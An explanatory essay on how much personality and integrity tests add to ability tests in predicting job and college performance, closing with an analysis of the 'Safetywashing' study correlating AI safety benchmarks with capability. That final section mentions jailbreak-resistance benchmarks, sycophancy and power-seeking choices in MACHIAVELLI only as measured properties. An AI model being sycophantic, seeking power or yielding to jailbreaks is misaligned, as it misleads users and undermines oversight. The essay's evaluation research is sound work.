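If the chain of shops hires the half of its applicants with the highest ability scores, the spread of those scores among its staff will be 60 percent of the spread among applicants. If it instead hires the 30 percent who do best on an interview that correlates .50 with ability, the spread will be 90 percent, and the validity will need little correction. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of selection method was about .50. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a less technical account, puts the share of concurrent studies at about 80 percent. Most of the studies to which researchers had been applying a large correction therefore needed little.

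Hunter's .51 for ability began as a raw correlation of .28. Correcting for error in the ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for the narrower range of scores among employees than among applicants raised it to .51. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants for each job. This implied that the spread among employees in a typical job was 67 percent of the spread among its applicants.

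Sackett and colleagues thought this implausible because the employers hadn't seen the test scores when they hired. Employers could have narrowed the range that much only by using another method that correlated at least .80 with the test and hiring only about one applicant in twenty. In 264 later studies of the same test, the figure was 94 percent. With that figure, the usual formula would raise the .36 to only about .38.

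Sackett and colleagues did not correct the ability studies for range restriction. They also included jobs at all levels of complexity and added the later American studies and two European meta-analyses. Their average validity was .31, compared with the earlier .51. About three-quarters of the drop comes from removing the range correction, and the rest from the change in jobs and studies.

One commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objects that most of the new estimates are basically the old ones without the range correction. It argues that Sackett and colleagues relied too much on the premise that most of the studies were concurrent. The objection has some force, because leaving out the correction assumes there was no range restriction when the amount is unknown. Sackett and colleagues accept that their figures may be slightly too low, but prefer a small underestimate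 to a large overestimate.

Even when they assumed the most narrowing they considered plausible for an average concurrent study, and less reliable ratings, the validity of ability rose only to .36. To restore the .51, critics would need evidence that employers had already selected strongly on something very close to ability.

Critics have also objected to combining simple and complex jobs, because ability predicts performance better in complex ones. Sackett and colleagues had already argued that combining jobs makes the comparison fairer, since meta-analyses of other tests do the same. An average over all jobs is suitable for ranking selection methods, but an employer hiring engineers should expect an ability test to predict performance better than it does on average.

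Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates but doubted that anyone should use corrected validities for selection. Some practitioners were relieved by the new figures and told Sackett and colleagues that they had never matched the old validities in their own studies. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit the lower figures better than the old ones.

The argument about concurrent studies doesn't affect the .41 for integrity, which came from predictive studies. Sackett and colleagues used a different formula that raised it to .44, because the employers had probably used other information besides the integrity test. They then averaged the .44 with the .18 from Van Iddekinge and colleagues, weighting by sample size, and got .31. Averaging is a reasonable way to represent an unresolved disagreement, but neither meta-analysis supports a value near .31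 for applicants.

For conscientiousness, they combined newer meta-analyses, mostly without a range correction, and got .19 instead of .31. The table in their 2023 article gives .21. Questionnaires that ask specifically about behaviour at work had a higher validity, .25. This suggests that some of the advantage of integrity tests over ordinary personality questionnaires may come from asking about work.

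### The increment with the revised figures

The table shows the same calculation for the old and new validities. In every case, the calculation assumes that the disposition score is uncorrelated with ability. The .23 for ability is an updated estimate from the 2023 article by Sackett and colleagues. The percentages use unrounded gains, so the first two differ by one percentage point from Schmidt and Hunter's published figures.

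| Ability | Added test | R | Gain in R | Percentage gain | ΔR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .51 | Integrity, .41 | .65 | .14 | 28 | .17 |
| .51 | Conscientiousness, .31 | .60 | .09 | 17 | .10 |
| .31 | Integrity, .31 | .44 | .13 | 41 | .10 |
| .23 | Integrity, .31 | .39 | .16 | 68 | .10 |
| .31 | Integrity, .44 | .54 | .23 | 74 | .19 |
| .31 | Integrity, .18 | .36 | .05 | 16 | .03 |
| .31 | Conscientiousness, .19 | .36 | .05 | 17 | .04 |

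With the revised averages, adding an integrity test raises validity from .31 to .44. The percentage gain is larger than in 1998, but the combined validity is much lower than the 1998 estimate of .65. With the lower estimate for ability, the gain rises to 68 percent while the combined validity falls to .39. A publisher could truthfully advertise the 68 percent gain even though the integrity test is no better at predicting performance than before.

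The last column explains the pattern. When two scores are uncorrelated, the second explains extra variance equal to the square of its validity. An integrity test with a validity of .31 therefore adds about 10 percent of the variance whether ability has a validity of .51 or .23. Hunter's disputed correction greatly affects the estimated value of ability tests and the percentage gain, but not the variance that integrity adds.

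The uncertainty about the integrity test's validity matters much more. If the validity is .44, the test adds 19 percent to the variance explained, more than the 10 percent that ability explains on its own under some measures. If it is .18, the test adds 3 percent, about as much as an ordinary conscientiousness questionnaire.

Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for converting these gains into money. The annual value of a better test, per person hired, is the gain in validity multiplied by the standard deviation of the dollar value of employees' output and by the average standardized test score of the people hired. They put the standard deviation at 40 percent of salary or more. The average score is about .80 if the employer hires the top half of applicants. For a job that pays $40,000, the integrity test was worth about $1,800 per hire per year with the 1998 validities. It is worth about $1,600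 with the revised averages and $2,000 if ability has a validity of .23. With an integrity validity of .18, the value falls to about $600, before the cost of testing.

Validity also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimated that in about one in ten settings, the validity of an integrity test would be below .05, too low to noticeably improve on predictions from ability alone. Part of that spread comes from the disagreement between the two meta-analyses, so the estimate may exaggerate how much validity varies. Even so, the spread is hard to reconcile with the 1993 claim that validity is constant.

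The third row slightly favours integrity, because its .31 is corrected for range restriction and the .31 for ability isn't. When both are corrected only for error in the ratings, integrity has a validity of .25 and adds .09. With no corrections, the average validities are .24 for ability, .18 for integrity and .30 for the two combined. Integrity therefore still adds .06 without any of the disputed corrections, about a quarter of ability's own validity.

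Lower validities for single tests matter less for the combinations that many employers use. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of ability tests, integrity tests, conscientiousness questionnaires, structured interviews and biographical questionnaires, from one method alone to all five. The average validity was .47 with the revised figures and .51 with the older ones. Ability is also no longer the obvious test to put first. If ability has a validity of .23 and integrity .31, adding integrity to ability raises validity by .16, while adding ability to integrity raises it by only .08.

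These calculations all assume that disposition and ability are unrelated. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that personality traits correlate about .10 with ability on average. If that also held for integrity, the gain with the revised averages would fall only from .13 to .11. But the calculation still combines averages from different groups of people, so it can't show whether ability and integrity overlap more in a particular occupation, or whether integrity matters more among the most able workers.

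Calculating incremental validity for counterproductive behaviour also requires ability's validity for that criterion. Schmidt and Hunter's tables don't include it, because they cover only job performance and training. If ability were unrelated to theft, all of an integrity test's validity would be incremental, but the 1993 estimate of that validity was only .13 for theft by applicants who were later hired. A validity of .13 leaves more than 98 percent of the variance in theft unexplained, even if no other available measure predicts theft better.

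## Studies that measured ability, personality and outcomes in the same people

Researchers who give ability and personality tests to the same people can measure how much the two overlap instead of assuming it. If they also record how those people perform, they can analyze several outcomes separately.

Wood (2011), in *Integrity, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism, and Ability*, reported one of the missing correlations, the one between integrity and ability. Integrity scores had no substantial relation to ability scores in 211 job applicants, or in 317 volunteers who took new questionnaires. This supports the zero correlation that Schmidt and Hunter used. In both groups, though, more conscientious people did slightly worse on tests of acquired knowledge, so adding a conscientiousness measure to an ability test might improve prediction a little more than the usual calculation suggests. Wood did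 not measure job performance, so the study could not show how much either trait adds.

### Project A

In the 1980s, the US Army ran Project A, a research programme meant to improve how it chose recruits and assigned them to jobs. In the summer and autumn of 1985, researchers measured the ability, personality and job performance of soldiers who had served for 19 months on average. *Project A Validity Results* (McHenry, Hough and colleagues, 1990) related the test scores to performance in nine jobs, including infantryman, vehicle mechanic and medical specialist. The figures below come from a 1987 version of that analysis, printed in the U.S. Army Research Institute's *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (1992). *Selection Validation, Differential Prediction, Validity Generalization, and Classification Efficiency* (Oppler, McCloy and colleagues)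 reports complete data for 4,039 soldiers.

The researchers measured general cognitive ability with the soldiers' scores on the ASVAB, the Army's existing aptitude test. They added tests of spatial ability, computerized tests of perception and coordination, and three questionnaires, on temperament, vocational interests and the rewards soldiers wanted from a job. The temperament questionnaire gave scores for achievement orientation, dependability, emotional adjustment and physical condition.

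These measures produced 74 scores, too many for a job such as radio operator, which had only 289 soldiers. The researchers merged them into 24 scores (11 cognitive and 13 non-cognitive) and adjusted the results for overfitting.

They measured performance with hands-on tests of job tasks, written tests of job knowledge, ratings and Army records. From these they formed five dimensions:

- Core technical proficiency is skill at the central tasks of the job, such as loading a tank's main gun.
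- General soldiering proficiency is skill at tasks every soldier must be able to do, such as finding a position on a map or putting on a gas mask.
- Effort and leadership covers trying hard, persevering in bad conditions and supporting other soldiers.
- Personal discipline covers following regulations, self-control and staying out of trouble.
- Physical fitness and military bearing covers physical condition and soldierly appearance.

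The first two dimensions come mainly from tests, and the other three from ratings and records. The dimensions are distinct in practice. Technical proficiency correlated between .48 and .83 with general soldiering, depending on the job, but between −.18 and .10 with fitness in eight of the nine jobs.

The table gives the average multiple correlation across jobs between each set of scores and each dimension, corrected for narrowed range.

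| Criterion | General cognitive ability | Temperament | All 13 non-cognitive scores | All 24 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | .63 | .26 | .44 | .67 |
| General soldiering proficiency | .65 | .25 | .44 | .70 |
| Effort and leadership | .31 | .33 | .38 | .44 |
| Personal discipline | .20 or less | .32 | .35 | .37 |
| Fitness and bearing | .20 or less | .37 | .38 | .42 |

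The 11 cognitive scores together correlated .65 with technical proficiency, and adding all 13 non-cognitive scores raised the correlation only to .67. For general soldiering, the correlation rose from .69 to .70. Temperament can therefore have added almost nothing to either prediction, even though it correlated about .25 with each outcome on its own. For effort and leadership, the same 13 scores raised the correlation from .32 to .44, which increased the variance explained from about 10 percent to 19 percent.

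Disposition mattered most for discipline and fitness, the last two dimensions. General cognitive ability predicted them with a validity of .20 or less, so the other scores added at least .17 for discipline and .22 for fitness. Spatial ability and coordination also had validities of .20 or less, so most of this gain came from the questionnaires. Adding all the cognitive tests to the questionnaires would have raised validity by only .02 and .04, respectively.

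The same questionnaires, given to the same soldiers, therefore added almost nothing to ability tests for some outcomes and predicted others better than the ability tests did. Much of this difference comes from how the outcomes were defined. The Army's researchers defined technical proficiency as how well soldiers can do their tasks "given a willingness to do so". That definition excludes willingness, so a measure of willingness could hardly improve the prediction. The tests of job tasks also measured maximum performance, whereas ratings of effort and records of punishment measured typical performance.

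An employer who uses one overall rating as the criterion mixes such outcomes in unknown proportions. A temperament questionnaire will then seem to add a lot where supervisors mostly reward reliability and little where they mostly reward technical skill, even if it measures the same thing in both places. This mixing may also explain some of the gap between ability's .63 here and the average of about .31 in the revised meta-analyses, which rely mainly on supervisors' ratings. In Project A, ability predicted effort and leadership, a dimension based largely on ratings, at .31.

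#### Checking the assumption of no overlap

Project A also shows how much a calculation can overstate combined validity when it assumes that two sets of predictors are unrelated. For technical proficiency, cognitive scores had a validity of .65 and non-cognitive scores had a validity of .44. If the two sets were unrelated, their combined validity would be .78. It was actually .67, so adding the non-cognitive scores raised validity by .02 instead of .13. For effort and leadership, the same assumption gives a combined validity of .50, but the actual figure was .44.

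The best-weighted non-cognitive score must have correlated at least .45 with the best-weighted cognitive one, according to the formula for two predictors with a combined validity of .67. This overlap is surprising because the Army's researchers described the non-cognitive scores as relatively uncorrelated with the ASVAB. But regression gives more weight to those of the 13 scores that happen to go with technical skill. Vocational interests are a likely source of the overlap, because soldiers who like machinery probably know more about it, and the ASVAB tests mechanical knowledge. Interests predicted technical proficiency with a validity of .35, better than temperament did.

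#### Reasons for caution

The temperament figures could be too low, because some soldiers had left the Army for disciplinary reasons before the testing and would probably have scored low on the scales meant to predict such trouble. The researchers could correct for the narrowed range of aptitude using the 1980 ASVAB scores of a national sample of young people, but they had no such sample for temperament.

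The figures could also be higher than they would be for applicants, because this was a concurrent study of serving soldiers. The fitness result may be useful to an army, but it isn't much evidence about temperament, because its main predictor was the physical condition scale, which partly asked soldiers whether they were fit.

The Army began a predictive study in 1986 by testing recruits as they entered. Such studies lose a lot of data. Oppler and colleagues report that researchers later measured the performance of 6,815 of the soldiers, but only 3,163 of them had scores on every test and outcome.

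### Ability and recorded misconduct

How much disposition measures add to ability in predicting misconduct depends on who supplies the information and which behaviours count. Dilchert, Ones and colleagues (2007) found in *Cognitive ability predicts objectively measured counterproductive work behaviors* that abler police officers had less misconduct on record. They reasoned that ability should inhibit such behaviour. For example, an abler officer may better foresee the consequences of a theft or a false report.

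Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014) combined the available studies in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance* and found no general relation between general mental ability and bad behaviour at work. According to the summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, more able people reported as much bad behaviour as anyone else, but supervisors and others noticed less of it. Ability and personality predicted helpful behaviour at work about equally well, while personality accounted for nearly all the prediction of bad behaviour.

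Both results could be correct. Suppose a police force has 100 officers of high ability and 100 of low ability, and ten in each group break the rules in a given year. If the force catches two of the abler rule-breakers and four of the less able ones, its records will show half as much misconduct among the abler officers. Ability would then predict recorded misconduct even though it had no effect on conduct. Records can also mislead if, for example, abler officers move sooner into desk jobs, where they attract fewer complaints from the public.

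Self-reports, by contrast, depend on candour. If abler people misbehaved less but admitted more of what they did, self-reports could show no relation. The pattern also doesn't prove that abler people are better at hiding misconduct, since supervisors may give good workers the benefit of the doubt. To separate these explanations, researchers would need records and self-reports from the same people, and an estimate of how often each kind of misconduct is detected. Nye and Wee (2025), in *Do general mental ability and narrow abilities predict counterproductive work behavior?*, still describe direct research on ability and misconduct as relatively scarce.

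Integrity tests, by contrast, predict self-reported misconduct much better than misconduct in employers' records. Studies based on self-reports will therefore tend to find that integrity predicts a good deal and ability nothing. In studies based on records, the gap will tend to be smaller because ability predicts more and integrity less.

### College grades

Studies of students have much larger samples than studies of employees. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (2025) uses data from Project TALENT, which tested more than 300,000 American high-school students in 1960. The students took 59 tests of ability and knowledge and filled in personality questionnaires. In a five-year follow-up, 35,446 of those who had finished a bachelor's degree reported their average college grade.

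General ability, scored without the tests of general knowledge, correlated .32 with college grades, or .41 after correction for range restriction and measurement error in the grades. With those tests included, the raw correlation was .27. Conscientiousness had a corrected validity of .22.

Conscientiousness and ability correlated .22 among all the high-school students. With that overlap, the two together predict grades at about .43, a gain of about .02 over ability alone. Assuming no overlap would raise the combined figure to .47 and more than double the gain. The raw data on graduates give a similar gain, from .32 to about .34. The overlap here differs from Wood's negative result, which is a good reason to measure it in each population.

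College admissions offices also know applicants' high-school grades, and the questionnaire added little once these were included. Conscientiousness had a standardized weight of .13 when ability was the only other predictor. When the researchers added high-school grades, its weight fell to .06, compared with .17 for ability and .34 for grades. Based on the published figures, conscientiousness explained about 0.3 percent of the variance beyond the other two predictors. The multiple correlation for all three was .46.

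Conscientiousness may still matter once students reach college. About half of its relation to college grades ran through high-school grades, presumably because conscientious pupils work harder and so get better marks. High-school grades therefore already reflect several years of the trait's effects. A questionnaire is most likely to be worth using where no such record exists, as with a school leaver applying for a first job.

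Two features of the study probably make it understate the value of conscientiousness. It excluded students who dropped out, who may have been less conscientious than those who graduated, and its conscientiousness score combined only two scales, tidiness and maturity. The study also used self-reported grades, but this is a smaller concern because earlier research it cites found a correlation of .90 between college students' reports and official records.

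#### Good predictors that added nothing

The other four traits in the five-factor model of personality all predicted college grades, but none improved on the prediction from conscientiousness alone. Similarly, most of the individual ability tests added nothing to the prediction from general ability. The table gives each test's raw correlation with college grades, then its partial correlation, which is the correlation among students with the same general ability.

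| Test | Correlation with grades | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Word functions in sentences | .30 | .11 |
| Reading comprehension | .26 | .04 |
| Vocabulary | .22 | .01 |
| Mathematics knowledge | .21 | −.03 |
| Bible knowledge | .19 | .09 |
| Mechanical reasoning | .05 | −.14 |
| Hunting knowledge | −.07 | −.10 |

Vocabulary seems to be a respectable predictor when used alone. Mechanical reasoning seems useless alone, but adding it to general ability raised the multiple correlation by .03, more than adding reading comprehension did. It acted as a suppressor, with a negative weight, perhaps because students who were good at mechanical problems more often chose engineering or other subjects with harsh grading.

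The results for the Bible and hunting tests suggest that some of the ability tests also measured disposition. A teenager's knowledge of hunting depends on how they spend their free time as well as on their intelligence. A general ability score built from such tests will partly reflect interests and habits, which may be why the score that excluded these tests predicted grades better.

### Is performance ability multiplied by motivation?

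All the increments so far rest on the assumption that the effects of ability and disposition add up. Many psychologists have believed that they multiply. Victor Vroom, whose theory of work motivation dates from 1964, held that the effects of ability and motivation are "not additive but interactive". On this view, neither ability nor effort achieves anything without the other. If that were right, an average increment would be misleading, because a disposition test would be most useful among the most able applicants.

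Researchers test the idea by adding the product of the two scores to the regression:

performance = a + b·ability + c·disposition + d·(ability × disposition)

The effect of one more point of ability is then b + d·disposition. If d is zero, ability has the same effect at every level of disposition and the model is additive. If d is positive, ability has a larger effect in more motivated people, as the multiplicative theory predicts.

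Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson (1998), in *Ability personality interactions when predicting job performance*, used four data sets, one of them from Project A, to test whether multiplying ability and personality scores together improved predictions of job performance. They expected to find interactions because three recent studies had reported them, but they found no more than chance would produce.

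A single study's failure to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists, because interactions are hard to detect, partly due to measurement error. If two uncorrelated scores each have a reliability of .80, their product has a reliability of only .64. To address this, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, asked the original researchers for raw data or new analyses, corrected for the unreliability of the product and combined the results. Each analysis included between 40 and 55 samples and roughly 8,500 to 11,300 people.

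The additive effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in job performance that the full model explained, and their interaction accounted for about 9 percent. If the model explained 20 percent of all the variance in performance, the interaction would therefore contribute less than two percentage points. When an interaction appeared, it often did not have the expected form, because ability mattered no more among highly motivated people than among less motivated people.

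The college data also show little interaction between ability and conscientiousness. Among students low in conscientiousness (the 16th percentile), a rise of one standard deviation in ability went with a rise of .19 in grade average on a four-point scale. Among those high in conscientiousness (the 84th percentile), the rise was .21. With more than 35,000 students, the difference was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The same study cites work that found no interaction among 3,775 German pupils and a weak one in mathematics among 18,637 others.

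The multiplicative theory may still hold at the extremes. Someone with no motivation will presumably achieve nothing, however able, but few such people get hired or finish a degree. Within the range that employers see, a high score on one measure can make up for a moderate score on the other, and a disposition test should improve prediction about as much among able applicants as among the rest.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that motivation measured as a passing state, such as the effort someone is putting into a particular task, predicted performance better than motivation measured as a lasting trait. Integrity and conscientiousness questionnaires measure lasting traits. They may add less to the prediction of performance than motivation itself could, because an applicant's general tendencies only roughly indicate how hard they will work on a given job.

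Misconduct may be an exception to the additive rule. Harris's doctoral dissertation, *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality and Counterproductive Work Behaviour*, combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into one broad trait. In two studies, this trait predicted misconduct most strongly among people of low ability. *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2024) likewise argues that an interaction is needed to explain the conflicting results on ability and misconduct. Able people with difficult personalities may foresee the consequences of misconduct and restrain themselves. If the interaction holds up in larger samples, a personality test will improve the prediction of misconduct least among the most able applicants, whereas the multiplicative theory implies the reverse for performance.

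## Correlations between AI safety benchmarks and general capability

Project A recorded soldiers' performance as well as their test scores. AI researchers have more often collected only test scores. They run safety and ability benchmarks on the same models and correlate the scores, which gives r₁₂ but no information about how the models behave in use.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability across dozens of models and benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general capability and the amount of computation used in training. They worried that a company could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise along with its other scores, and advertise this as an advance in safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

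### From twelve benchmarks to one score

The main analysis covers 26 chat models, which are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Every model took 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and several tests of common sense. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Standardize each benchmark across the models. Otherwise the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores would dominate.
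2. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, with squares that add up to 1, that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible between models.
3. Calculate each model's weighted total. This is its capability score.
4. Express every safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and calculate its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares the order in which two measures rank the models.

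If the weights were equal, each would be about .29, and a model one standard deviation above average on all 12 benchmarks would score about 3.5. Actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The first component captured 70.8 percent of the variance in the benchmark results. The ability benchmarks correlated .675 with each other on average. If every pair correlated exactly that much, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × .675)/12, or 70 percent. The result is therefore about what one would expect if all the tests shared a single general factor and each also had some variation of its own. The idea of GMA rests on the same pattern in people's test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, draws this parallel explicitly by treating benchmarks as a battery of cognitive tests and model releases as the people taking them.

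Twelve tests that correlate .675 with one another have a total score with a reliability of about .96. Random error in the capability score should therefore create only a small false increment of the kind Westfall and Yarkoni described. Abilities that none of the tests covers are a bigger concern. All 12 consist of questions or short text problems, so the score reflects little of how well a model can carry out a long task with tools.

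Rank correlations aren't affected by a benchmark's uneven scale, but they don't show how large the differences between models are. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for harmful and power-seeking choices, changed little from one model to another. The benchmark can still have a sizeable correlation with capability because the small differences vary fairly consistently with it.

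### Results for the models of 2024

Ren and colleagues compare their correlations with two reference values, the average correlation of .675 between ability benchmarks and the correlation of .815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. They call any correlation below .40 low. The table lists some of their results for chat models, with the square of each correlation, which is the proportion of the variance in ranks that the benchmark shares with capability.

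| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | .89 | 79% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | .82 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the true answer over a common misconception | .81 | 66% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | .79 | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | .62 | 39% |
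| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less preference for stereotyped sentences | .29 | 8% |
| RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | .20 | 4% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resists computer-optimized attack text | −.28 | 8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attack prompts that people wrote | −.31 | 10% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resists attack prompts that another AI model refined | −.43 | 18% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventures | −.50 | 25% |
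| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's own view less often | −.67 | 45% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −.88 | 77% |

The figure for calibration error is its correlation with MMLU accuracy, not with the capability score. For most benchmarks, correlations with training computation were similar to those with the capability score. Across the 21 models with usable estimates of training computation, it correlated .92 with QuALITY and .82 with ETHICS.

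Some of the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with general capability were never direct measures of safety. Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA (.78), a set of graduate-level science questions, to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check. They need questions that are hard for the supervisor, and a model's own score isn't meant to show how well anyone supervised it. The high correlation is a good reason not to report such a score as a safety result, but it is poor evidence against the oversight methods.

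Comparisons between parts of the same benchmark are more informative. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people. In the ambiguous version, the context doesn't settle the answer, so any confident answer may come from a stereotype. The unambiguous version gives the answer in the context, so a model only has to read carefully. The correlation with capability is −.37 for the ambiguous version and .77 for the unambiguous one. The benchmark's creators included the unambiguous version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported it as a safety metric.

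AdvGLUE is meant to test whether a model can cope with hostile input. It adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. AdvGLUE scores correlate .66 with general capability, and scores on the corresponding original tasks correlate .62, so the additions did not make the scores less correlated with capability.

The scoring method can affect a benchmark's correlation with general capability as much as the benchmark's content does. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a correlation of .81. When models wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether these were true, the correlation fell to .33, because even a weak model can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment". It rose to .73 when the score also counted whether the answers were informative. Neither version distinguishes lies from mistakes, which the later MASK honesty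 benchmark is designed to do.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70 percent confidence to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be right. Even a weak model could be well calibrated if its confidence matched its low accuracy, so calibration could be a safety property distinct from ability. Whether a calibration score is also distinct from ability depends on the formula used to compute it.

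The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. For a model's confidence in its chosen answers, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and a is its actual accuracy on answers with that confidence. The first part is the squared calibration error. The second part, which statisticians call refinement, does not depend on whether the stated confidence is right. It shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

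A model can have a better (lower) Brier score than a better-calibrated model if it answers more questions correctly. Suppose one model gets 60 percent of its answers right and always states 60 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + .60 × .40 = .24. A second model gets 90 percent right but always states 80 percent confidence. Its calibration is off by ten points, but its Brier score is .01 + .90 × .10 = .10, less than half the first model's.

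The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, so it leaves out refinement. Ren and colleagues reversed both measures so that higher scores were better. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score then correlated .955 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error correlated .20. The correlations were similar for image-recognition models, at .985 and .15.

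The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because accuracy then hardly changes. RMS calibration error also correlated with accuracy on two other sets of questions, at .48 and .39. The first correlation is above the researchers' own limit of .40 for a low correlation.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognize what people consider right, correlates strongly and positively with capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what a model does when it has a choice, correlate negatively with it. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest that tests of ethical knowledge tend to measure capability and tests of propensity may not. They offer this distinction only for discussion and insist that researchers should measure the correlation each time instead of relying on it.

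This distinction resembles the one between maximum and typical performance in hiring, and another of their results fits it. Scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, correlate .72 with capability, as one would expect if more capable models are better at finding the preferred answers.

The caution is also justified. The part of ETHICS about duties correlates only .39 with capability, while the part about utilitarian judgements correlates .75, although both test knowledge to the same degree. The sycophancy test, which is clearly a propensity measure, correlates more strongly with capability in absolute terms than Chatbot Arena does. In these data, the two groups differ mainly in the direction of the correlation.

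A safety benchmark can correlate negatively with capability even if more capable models aren't worse disposed. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no further training in conversation or refusal. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated −.79 with capability across these models, compared with −.31 across chat models. This is probably because a weak base model fails to produce anything harmful even when the attack works, and the benchmark counts that failure as resistance. Refusal training gives chat models another way to resist, which depends less on ability.

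### Why overlap doesn't settle incremental validity

The audit has no criterion, so it lacks two of the three correlations needed to calculate an increment: those of capability and of the safety benchmark with the criterion. Suppose the criterion is how reliably agents keep within their permissions, and capability correlates .30 with it. ETHICS, whose overlap with capability is .82, would add nothing to the prediction if it correlated .25 with the criterion. CrowS-Pairs, whose overlap is .29, would add nothing if it correlated .09. If both benchmarks correlated .40 with the criterion, ETHICS would explain an additional 7 percent of the variance and CrowS-Pairs an additional 11 percent. In this example, the large difference in overlap affects the increment, but less than the correlations with the criterion do, and nobody has measured those.

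A low correlation with capability is especially easy to overrate. Ren and colleagues write in one place that it indicates a benchmark measures something distinct from capability, and in another that it "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". The second statement is safer, because a low correlation can have several causes. Capability leaves 92 percent of the variance in models' CrowS-Pairs ranks unexplained, and the rest could reflect bias, some other trait or noise. To check for noise, researchers could split the questions into random halves and see whether the models rank in the same order on both.

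The correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and capability was −.32 across base models and .29 across chat models. For the ambiguous BBQ questions, the sign changed in the opposite direction, from .31 in base models to −.37 in chat models. Conversational training may have changed how bias relates to ability, but chance could also produce these differences. With 26 models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around .29 runs from about −.1 to .6. The true uncertainty is greater, because the interval treats the models as independent and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

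How much two measures overlap depends on the size of their correlation, not its sign. Sycophancy correlates with capability at −.67 and shares 45 percent of its rank variance with it, compared with .62 and 39 percent for Chatbot Arena. Yet in the audit, Arena counts as an alignment benchmark that mostly reflects capability, and sycophancy counts as one that doesn't. That is reasonable if the worry is safetywashing, because a company can't improve its sycophancy score by making the model bigger. But a firm that knows the models' capability scores can guess their sycophancy ranking more accurately than their Arena ranking.

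WMDP is an extreme case. It is a reverse-scored test of hazardous knowledge, so its correlation of −.88 with capability is weak evidence about disposition. It is meant to check whether developers have removed that knowledge from an otherwise capable model.

The wide range of models is another reason to be careful with the high correlations. The weakest model in the audit has half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the largest has 180 billion. Nobody choosing an agent for a serious task would consider both. Such a wide range raises the correlations, which is the reverse of the narrowed-range problem in personnel selection. If the candidates a firm is considering vary half as much in capability as the 26 models did, a correlation of .82 would fall to about .58, and the benchmark would have more room to improve on predictions from capability alone.

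### Where safety research should go

A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A model that gives fewer false answers is safer to rely on for medical information, whatever caused the improvement. So a high capabilities correlation can't show that truthfulness or robustness is unimportant, and Ren and colleagues don't argue that it does.

They answer that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse with scale, because a safety property that improves as models get larger will probably go on improving without those researchers' help. They base this on the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods designed around a fixed amount. They add that capability doesn't make AI safer overall, because the knowledge that reduces errors also increases what a malicious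 user could do.

This is a sensible rule for setting priorities, but it assumes that the correlation comes from scale itself. It may instead come from developers working on capability and safety at the same time. If the companies with the most computing power also spend the most on reducing false answers, capability and truthfulness will rise together, but truthfulness could stop improving when that spending stops. A correlation across models released over a year or so can't separate these explanations.

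This advice is also more for research funders than for buyers. Knowing that next year's models will both be better doesn't help a firm choose between two equally capable models today.

### Newer models

This audit covered downloadable models available by mid-2024. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, it clearly outperformed all the others. It already scored 100 percent on one ability benchmark and 96 percent on another, so a score based on these benchmarks would barely distinguish the much stronger models of 2026.

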